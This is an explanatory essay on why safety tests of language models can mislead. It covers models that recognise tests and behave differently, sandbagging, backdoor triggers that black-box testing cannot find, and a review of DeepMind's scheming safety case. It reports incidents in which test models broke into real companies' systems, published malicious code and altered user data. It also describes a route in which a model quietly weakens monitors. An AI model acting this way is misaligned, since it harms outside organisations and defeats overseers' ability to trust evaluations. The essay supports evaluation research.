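A model can also register the signs of a test without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. For every model, the best classifier scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from deployment prompts, on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it when deciding what to do. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.8. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of its activations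 found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Test recognition will probably become more common. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests, and that the improvement follows a regular mathematical curve. In an experiment that Hobbhahn describes, researchers removed every example that mentioned a test from the first stage of a model's training, but mentions of tests still increased later in training.

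Recognising a possible test also affects how a model behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI took transcripts in which a model had written that it might be in a test, deleted that reasoning and let the model continue. Covert misbehaviour became more common, and it became less common when they inserted such reasoning into other transcripts. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn regards these results as good evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested, but says that some questions about cause and effect remain.

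### A clean result from a model that may know

Suppose a developer runs 500 different scenarios to see whether a model will sabotage its employer's code, and the model never does. By the rule of three, the rate of sabotage under these conditions is probably below 0.6%. If the model wrote in 103 of the runs that it might be in a test, and the developer discards those runs, the limit rises only to about 0.75%.

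The other 397 runs are harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised some of them as tests without saying so. If it silently recognised all but 25, only those 25 would be evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the limit would be about 11%. Those 25 would probably be the least tempting scenarios, because an unguarded password next to an email about the model's replacement suggests a test, so the developer would know least about how the model behaves under strong temptation.

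More realistic tests can help because they give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But realism is hard to achieve. Hobbhahn says that his team now has a separate stage of work for convincing models that they are not being tested, and that the models' false beliefs make this harder. One scenario for OpenAI's o4-mini involved its successor, but the model did not accept that systems called o4 or o5 could exist, so the team had to rewrite the scenario to fit what the model found plausible. Testers who keep revising a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests may also end up with one that the model still recognises as a test without saying so.

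Making tests more realistic doesn't show how a model would act in situations that nobody thought to include. Testers also can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the most important situations will still have to be simulated. And if tests become hard to distinguish from real work, a model may mistake real work for a test.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

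This last mistake, or something that looked much like it, happened in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September, it disclosed a fourth and published a detailed assessment of the first three.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests.

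Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It decided to upload malicious code to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. To register an account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the code, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

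Another model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost access to its target when the machine shut down automatically. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was connected to a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and downloaded and altered the company's user data.

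In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets apparently because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on what the models wrote. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only 1 in 100 of its actions. Either it had misread evidence it was able to interpret correctly, or its statements did not reflect what it had worked out.

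### What they would do if they believed the targets were real

To investigate, Anthropic edited the transcripts at key moments, let the models continue and recorded what they did.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%; still acted outside its test environment in about 45% |
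| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | Never uploaded the code by its original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Internal model | None | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | Backed off in 100% |
| Internal model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | Backed off in 0% |
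| Opus 4.7 | None | Continued to engage the real site in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | Continued in about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | Continued in about 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Continued in 0% |

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, apparently because it could reach the site from the exercise. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. The model stopped when something made clear that the attack was forbidden, but believing that the target was real was not enough.

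The internal model stopped whenever it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real. But it seldom reached that conclusion unaided, and the replays suggest it was lucky that the model stopped when it did. The model also responded strongly to incentives. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing it to end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

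Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. If it had acted as it did because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that the targets were real should have made it more cautious, and they did not. But the model could say that a target might be real while still thinking it probably wasn't, and it dropped its original plan when a single line left no room for doubt. So Mythos 5 might well leave real targets alone if it were certain they were real. This would do little to protect the owners of real targets, because the model was so slow to become certain. A developer needs to know what a model will do when the targets are real, and that depends partly on how well the model judges the evidence.

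Reminders also lost their effect on Mythos 5 quickly. When a user message reminded it to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three more turns had passed. A test with one clear instruction followed by one decision would miss this decline, and the original incident ran to almost 1,900 actions.

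Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, with an automated tester that tried to draw out bad behaviour. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake, so the newer models' rates may overstate what they would do to real targets. The rates may also understate it, if the models would justify harming a real network in the same way. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in the exercise, such as an impossible task, arise in real use, so nobody can convert Claude Opus 5's 31% into a prediction about deployment.

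In the earlier experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were in a test, but in these runs, harmful behaviour coincided with the belief that nothing was real. A model that expects a grader to check its honesty has a reason to behave well, whereas one that thinks it is attacking a fake network may see no reason to hold back. Testers therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming it always makes a model look safer than it is.

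A configuration error only partly explains what happened. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents it assessed that the models had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the exercise. But its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

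Anthropic also looked for signs of information that Mythos 5 internally represented but had not written down, using a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tool's description included a sign that the environment was real. Because the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

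## What must be known about the inside of a model

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations because more than one explanation fitted what the model wrote and did. Every test that records only inputs and outputs has this problem. Two models can use different mechanisms to produce identical outputs throughout a test, and then behave differently on the next input because of those mechanisms.

### Two imaginary models

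A programmer could pass a 500-question test about breaking into computer networks with a look-up table that stores the correct answer to each question and returns nothing for any other input. The table would score 100% but couldn't answer a 501st question. Testers who went by the score would wrongly conclude that the table has a dangerous capability.

A system could contain a very capable model, a harmless model and a switch that checks whether an input comes from a test. The harmless model would answer test inputs, and the capable model would answer all others. Testers would see exactly what they would see if the whole system were harmless, so they would wrongly conclude that it lacks the capable model's abilities.

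Nobody believes that today's language models are look-up tables, and few people expect to find such a neat switch inside one, but test scores alone can't justify ruling out either possibility.

To rule out the look-up table, a developer can write new questions after training ends. The weights are fixed by then, so they can't contain stored answers to those questions, and a high score must come from something more general. This argument relies on facts about the model's history, namely when training stopped and whether the training data contained anything close to the new questions.

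If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, new questions won't reveal this, because they still look like test questions. To rule it out, the developer needs some reason to think that the model can't recognise tests, or that it behaves the same way when it does. Current models often recognise tests, so the developer needs the second reason, which is hard to establish from the model's behaviour alone.

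### How large the error can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the switch into a theorem. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except on certain inputs, called triggers. A tester draws inputs at random from a test set, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate how much harm the model will do in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models satisfies

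$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

- $m$ is the number of tests.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- $\delta$ is the probability that an input in deployment is a trigger.
- $L$ is how much more harmful the unsafe model's outputs are on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The last factor, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, is the probability that none of the tests contains a trigger. When that happens, the two models produce the same results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by $\delta L$, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

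Suppose that triggers make up half of all inputs in deployment but only one in 10,000 test inputs, and that the unsafe model does the maximum harm on each trigger and none otherwise. Then $\delta$ is 0.5, $L$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001. The safe model's true risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5. With 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance of seeing no triggers, and the theorem gives an error of at least

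$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{4} \times 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.11$$

This is conservative, because if no trigger turns up, any estimate between 0 and 0.5 is off by an average of 0.25 across the two models. The average error is therefore at least about 0.23.

More tests help if some of them can contain a trigger. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests give the tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. But if the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the last factor is always 1 and the minimum error stays at 0.125 even after a million tests.

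The theorem shows what is possible in the worst case, not how likely it is. Srivastava constructed the unsafe model for the proof and notes that the bounds don't imply that ordinary training produces such models. The proof also assumes that the two models match exactly on every input that isn't a trigger. A real unsafe model would probably differ on some of these inputs, for example by writing that it suspects a test.

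In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and a customer then drives it in a region where it snows all the time. The obvious remedy is to test the car in snow, but the engineers will think of this only if they know that snow affects cars, which they can't learn from a good record on dry roads.

Testers can also choose each input in the light of earlier outputs, as red-teamers do. The bound for these adaptive testers is much weaker:

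$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, this is about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller. The proof places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so that even a tester who can try any input is unlikely to find them. The triggers are then just as rare in deployment, so the unsafe model does little harm.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in deployment but that testers cannot find. Each trigger works like a digital key that only someone with a secret can make. Under standard but unproved assumptions, testers with realistic amounts of computing power could not find one by trying inputs. A saboteur might plant a backdoor like this, but a model seems much less likely to acquire one by accident in training.

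*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for alignment (roughly, whether a model has the aims its developer intended). A finite set of behavioural tests can fail to distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one. Recording the models' activations as well as their outputs might tell them apart, but the paper doesn't claim that current methods can do this reliably.

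### Other knowledge that testers can use

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 50% chance that a model can't carry out a certain attack, a 45% chance that it can and will show this in a test, and a 5% chance that it can but will hide it. If the model then fails to carry out the attack in a long series of tests, the second possibility is nearly ruled out. These failures are equally likely under the other two possibilities, so their ratio stays at ten to one. The developer should now be about 91% confident that the model lacks the capability, and more tests of the same kind can't raise this figure.

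To become more confident, the developer needs evidence about whether the model is hiding something. Some of it can come from how the model was trained. If the developer kept a subject out of the training data, poor answers about it are more likely to reflect ignorance. Knowing how a model was trained can also make a good result less convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate is weak evidence about other situations because Anthropic had trained the model on similar scenarios. But nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour from its training data. For example, removing mentions of tests from one model's early training did not stop it from mentioning them later.

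Similar models are another source of evidence. A company that has released ten models and watched what users did with them knows how well its tests predicted what happened after release. This record helps only if a new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. The first reasoning models did not, and forecasts based on earlier models badly underestimated their mathematical ability.

Testers can also rely on regularities in behaviour, such as a success rate that falls steadily as tasks get longer. They need to know that the pattern will continue, but not why the success rate falls. However, a regularity found only in tests can't rule out that the model behaves differently outside them.

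Understanding how a model produces its answers could provide more direct evidence, because researchers could check whether it contains anything like the switch without first finding an input that triggers it. Nobody yet understands a large model that well, so developers combine partial internal evidence with the other kinds.

### When behaviour is evidence of an ability

Some researchers think that a model's behaviour shows very little about what it can do unless we know something about how it works. Rushing (2024) examines this view in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Its supporters point out that people readily see minds where there are none, as they did with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They propose that success on a behavioural test is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has some feature that the ability requires. Understanding language,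 for example, might require symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to.

Rushing shows that this rule has a very odd consequence. Suppose we want to know whether a system understands language, and we assign these probabilities:

| Feature | Test result | Probability that it understands |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 80% |
| Present | Failed | 60% |
| Absent | Passed | 30% |
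| Absent | Failed | 10% |

If we know whether the feature is present, passing the test raises the probability of understanding. But the rule also requires that passing leave this probability unchanged when we don't know whether the feature is present. For the overall probability of understanding to be 40% after either result, for example, the feature has to be present in 20% of the systems that pass and 60% of those that fail. Failing the test would then be evidence that a system has the feature. As Rushing puts it, we should become more inclined to think that a trash can has symbol grounding after it fails to answer our questions.

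This happens because the rule conflicts with what its supporters believe about causes. If the feature helps produce understanding, and understanding helps produce good answers, then good answers are some evidence of the feature.

A more moderate critic could say that behaviour is only very weak evidence. Rushing argues that this usually leads to the same absurdity unless we expect impressive behaviour to be very common. But the critic seems to have another way out, because the proof allows behaviour to be weak evidence overall as long as it is also weak evidence in one of the two groups, the systems with the feature or the systems without it. A critic who thinks that fluent answers provide almost no evidence about a system without symbol grounding could accept that.

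Rushing recommends listing the plausible explanations of how a system produces its behaviour, estimating how likely each one is, and revising the estimates when a result is surprising. Under this approach, a correct answer to a newly written question is strong evidence against the explanation that the system is a look-up table. A failure on a dangerous task is harder to interpret because the model may be deceiving its testers, a possibility Rushing deliberately sets aside. The argument therefore supports treating success as evidence of a capability more strongly than it supports treating failure as evidence that the capability is missing.

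### Whether developers have to look inside

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside models. Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a disposition is logically independent of this work. Testers can find out how difficult a problem has to be before a model fails, and they don't need to explain the failure in terms of the model's weights to do so.

The testers can even start with a wrong hypothesis about which features of a situation matter. Voudouris and colleagues point out that early thermometry researchers made progress with incorrect theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them later.

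Hubinger disagrees about deceptive models. He trusts fine-tuning to reveal what a model can do, but not what it aims to do, because a deceptive model can appear to have good aims just by behaving well during the test. Testers would face a capable adversary trying to avoid detection, and Hubinger thinks it may be easier to find a training method that doesn't produce deceptive models. He also worries that if passing outside tests came to count as being safe, companies would have little reason to do anything harder.

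Hubinger's alternative is an understanding-based evaluation, which would assess whether the developer knows what kind of model its training produced and why. The requirements would become stricter as capability tests showed models becoming more powerful. He would also keep behavioural tests, because they can catch many failures and might one day catch a deceptive model that researchers could then study.

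It is unclear how a developer could demonstrate such understanding. One candidate method is causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, scramble the parts they consider irrelevant, and check whether the behaviour survives. Hubinger objects that the explanation "every part of the model matters" would pass because it leaves nothing to scramble, even though researchers would have learned nothing from it.

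The system with the switch suggests that both sides are right about different cases. If the switch responds to a feature testers can add or remove, such as a mention of grading, they can discover that feature's effect from the outside. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they changed what models believed about their grader. But if every input testers can construct makes the switch select the harmless model, the measured curve will be flat, and they will have no sign that anything is missing.

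Records of real use could fill in some of that missing part of the curve, because real use isn't a test. But a company gets most of these records only after releasing the model. A model might also behave well for months if it never had the rare opportunity that would make it misbehave.

### Scoring predictions made in advance

A developer who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes scoring such predictions and describes how a regulator might do so before approving a release.

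1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator prepares new tests of the same kind of task with more varied inputs.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer, in a controlled setting where the developer can't run them on the model.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator or the developer runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

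If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. Twenty yes-or-no questions would be enough to detect a large difference from chance. A developer who tossed a coin for each answer would have only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

Accuracy can be misleading, though. If the model fails 18 of the 20 tests, a developer who always predicts failure will be 90% accurate without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into training it. Underestimating a dangerous capability also usually does more harm than overestimating it, but if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will have a reason to exaggerate. Chan therefore also proposes grading the reasoning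 behind the predictions.

Chan acknowledges that predicting results may not be worth the effort. A developer who is unsure how far its results generalise could run more tests instead. If those also come out well, it may not matter much that some results were surprising. Predictions have an advantage when the developer can't run every relevant test, because they show how well it predicts results it hasn't seen.

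Hubinger doubts that this skill carries over to the cases that matter most. A developer might predict a model's ordinary answers by knowing the kind of text it imitates, or by training a similar model and observing it. Neither method requires understanding why the model behaves as it does. The regulator also can't test a case in which the model would act against its developer, because nobody knows how to create one safely. A developer could therefore predict every tested case correctly and still be wrong about that one.

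A stricter test would ask developers to predict the probabilities that a model gives to the next token, across hundreds of varied prompts. They would have to do this without running the model or using any other AI system whose outputs they couldn't predict in the same way. To do well, they might have to understand a good deal about the model's internal structure. But a dishonest developer could cheat by training the model to give simple, predictable outputs unless the prompt contained a secret string. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed cars to reduce their emissions during official tests.

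Bad predictions would be informative despite these weaknesses, because a developer that can't forecast its model's results on new tests of a familiar kind has little basis for claims about much less familiar situations.

### How well internal evidence predicts behaviour

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", helping to show whether a model that appears safe in training will be safe in deployment. For that to work, what researchers learn about a model's internals must hold for inputs unlike the ones they studied. The study found two encouraging signs of this. Its method learned to identify concepts from text alone but also worked on images. One feature (a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept) responded both to general discussion of security flaws and to actual flaws in code.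 The study calls these observations very preliminary.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some result could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible and predict what the model will do on new inputs.

They illustrate the need for predictions with a model that translates English to Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. Researchers find a unit in the network that makes the model use the masculine form. The unit might respond to doctors, in which case the model may be biased, or it might respond to men. Both interpretations fit every example in the training data, and their predictions differ only for new cases, such as a sentence about a female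 doctor.

Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found that none clearly met all three standards. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations, came closest. Lee and colleagues rated them as reproducible, and as possibly falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a list of features, did worse on reproducibility. In one study, a refusal-related feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

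A more direct test of an interpretability tool is whether it helps someone predict a model's behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on behaviour that arose naturally in conversations with language models.

1. They gave a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour that appeared in at least 30% of the responses.
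3. The investigator edited the prompt in various ways, collected 30 new responses each time and measured how often the behaviour occurred.
4. A judge checked whether the experiments supported the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function for producing random numbers. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although it didn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names were evidently misleading it.

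Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by no more than 15. Another AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

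In some runs, the predictor could also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). The table shows how well three predictors ranked the true claims above the false ones in a set of 1,294. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
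|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The results were similar for a second target model, and changing the number of tool calls made no meaningful difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

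The tools affected individual predictions, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set for their channels, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. It therefore predicted that changing the default would have no effect, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

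The tools' descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included that link for three. The predictor therefore had to infer causes from concepts that appeared together, which it could do nearly as well from the conversation alone.

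People who use such tools often say they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation. They gave a short description of each behaviour to two Claude models that had finished training before the results were published. For every case, each model included the published explanation among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The explanations in these cases were therefore not hard to think of without the tool.

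This study has important limits. It covered only tools that read activations, so methods that trace a model's computations through its weights might do better. The predictors couldn't alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. Every behaviour in the study also had a cause that editing the prompt could reveal. Karvonen and colleagues see the result mainly as a bad sign for harder questions, where no such edit exists.

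*Pando* (2026) ran a similar test on models that researchers had built to make decisions in known ways. An AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability method, and had to predict its decisions on other inputs. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, simple prompting did at least as well as any interpretability method. Access to a model's internals helped only when the method isolated the features that the decision depended on.

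Training models on the results of experiments worked better than reading activations. After Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of these results, the models became much better at predicting how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, including for prompts from a different source. But a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from regularities in behaviour rather than from any special access a model has to its own workings.

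### What a probe needs

Developers use internal evidence mostly where they can't check the answer any other way. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to investigate whether the models recognised tests without saying so or reasoned about their graders. No one knew the true answers, and Anthropic attached caveats to most of the examples.

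Suppose a developer has a probe that is meant to detect when a model recognises a test. To interpret its results, the developer needs to know how often it makes mistakes. Srivastava gives a formula for correcting them. If the probe flags a share $q$ of the transcripts, the true share $p$ is

$$p = \frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the probability that the probe flags a transcript in which the model recognised a test, and $\alpha_0$ is the probability that it does not flag a transcript in which the model did not recognise one.

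Suppose the probe catches 90% of known cases of recognition and wrongly flags 5% of transcripts without recognition. If it flags 14% of the transcripts from a new evaluation, the formula gives a true rate of about 11%. But if the probe catches only 45% of cases in the new evaluation and still wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts, the true rate is 22.5%. If it catches 90% but wrongly flags 14% of the other transcripts, the model may not have recognised any of the tests.

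So the result depends heavily on error rates that the developer can only measure on transcripts with known answers. The developer can get such transcripts by fine-tuning a model to recognise a particular cue, or by labelling prompts by hand as tests or real use. With hand labels, however, the probe learns which prompts are tests, whether or not the model treats them as tests. Either way, the developer has to assume that the probe will work equally well on a natural model that recognises tests in its own way, so the extrapolator's circle applies to activations as it does to outputs.

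Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption can fail. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies where researchers had trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept that is not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of the natural behaviours was usually something in the prompt itself, and nothing in the activations stood out.

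Srivastava also proves that a developer can use a probe with known error rates to estimate the risk in deployment, however rare the triggers are in testing. The proof assumes that the developer has a sample of inputs from deployment. A developer deciding whether to release a model before anyone has used it must build a substitute sample, and any difference between that sample and real use adds to the error.

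Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a model's internals and observing the effect. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's features for fake or suspicious content, the model behaved worse, which suggests that those features had been helping to keep it well behaved in tests. But the same features might also help the model detect suspicious requests in real use. If so, suppressing them would make its behaviour worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Lee and colleagues list this as a common problem, since changing a single feature often affects several behaviours.

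Developers can reduce the uncertainty by training a probe on several kinds of known case and testing it on a kind they held back. They might fine-tune some models to respond to a password, others to mentions of grading, and others to unrealistic details in a scenario. A probe that was trained on the first two kinds and also worked on the third would be more credible than one that had worked only on passwords. It might still miss a model that had learned to recognise tests during ordinary training, and the developer would have no known answers to check the probe against.

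## A complete inability argument under outside review

Test scores, elicitation experiments and internal evidence each support one part of the inference from a test to deployment. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to put these parts together. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers examined the argument and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

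### The form of the argument

DeepMind's case is that Gemini couldn't do severe damage even if its aims were bad. DeepMind does not try to show that the aims are good, which would be much harder. The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act against the wishes of the people in charge without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as where it is running and who is watching.

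1. To cause severe harm in the deployment, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Tests on proxy tasks indicate that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm in that deployment, even if it is misaligned.

If $H$ stands for "the model can cause severe harm", $S$ for "it has the stealth" and $A$ for "it has the awareness", the argument is

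$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise can survive one testing error, because the model needs to lack only one of the abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance each that the tests missed the model's stealth and its awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. But sandbagging could hide both abilities at once, and then the chance might be close to 10%. The first premise doesn't have this protection. If a model can cause severe harm without stealth, showing that it lacks stealth doesn't rule out that harm.

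DeepMind supports the stealth requirement by comparing the model to an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the oversight as well as on the model. Where monitoring is poor, a fairly clumsy model might be stealthy enough. The reviewers noticed that DeepMind calls this an inability argument, although part of it is an argument that people would catch the model.

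### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on the draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step if true. One defeater for the second premise is that the model failed the stealth tests on purpose. The method requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

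The reviewers first read the case separately so they wouldn't influence one another. Later, two of them each checked the logic of one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also drew up its own list of routes to severe harm and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour.

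The reviewers also held the case to the standard they would apply to a release decision, but it is unclear whether DeepMind used it for one. DeepMind cites the case in the document it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Some of the reviewers' complaints, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, matter less if the case was research.

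### Whether severe harm requires both abilities

To challenge the first premise, the reviewers looked for cases where people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the UK economy up to £2.3 billion. The update went out through a channel with privileged access to customers' machines, and the usual checks failed to catch the fault. In 2012, a botched software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over \$460 million.

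DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds: more than \$1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the \$1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by the reviewers' definition.

DeepMind's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which is broad enough to cover accidents like CrowdStrike's update. DeepMind could reply that its case is about deliberate harm, since much of its text refers to severe harm "via scheming", but the reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional. The accident also matters for deliberate harm, because if an undisguised damaging change can get through, a saboteur with the same access may only need to make one that looks like an ordinary mistake. Companies catch most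 of their faulty updates, so the saboteur couldn't count on any particular one getting through, but a model that writes much of a company's code would get many tries.

In one route to harm that the reviewers describe, a misaligned model that helps maintain Google's software loosens the pass mark in a safety test or adds an exception to a monitoring system. Each change is small and does no immediate damage, but a more capable successor later exploits the weakened defences. The reviewers thought such a model would not generally need stealth, because people cannot reliably check the large volume of code that AI writes. They rated the plausibility of this route as low to moderate, and rising.

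Another of their routes to severe harm doesn't require the model to have bad aims. Staff hand over more and more work to an AI system that has done well so far, until nobody understands the company's software well enough to notice when something goes wrong. A claim that the model cannot cause severe harm has to cover this route, although a case about scheming doesn't.

DeepMind's evidence for the other requirement, situational awareness, was two papers that it cited as expert consensus. The reviewers say these papers show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. That does not establish that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

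### What the test results support

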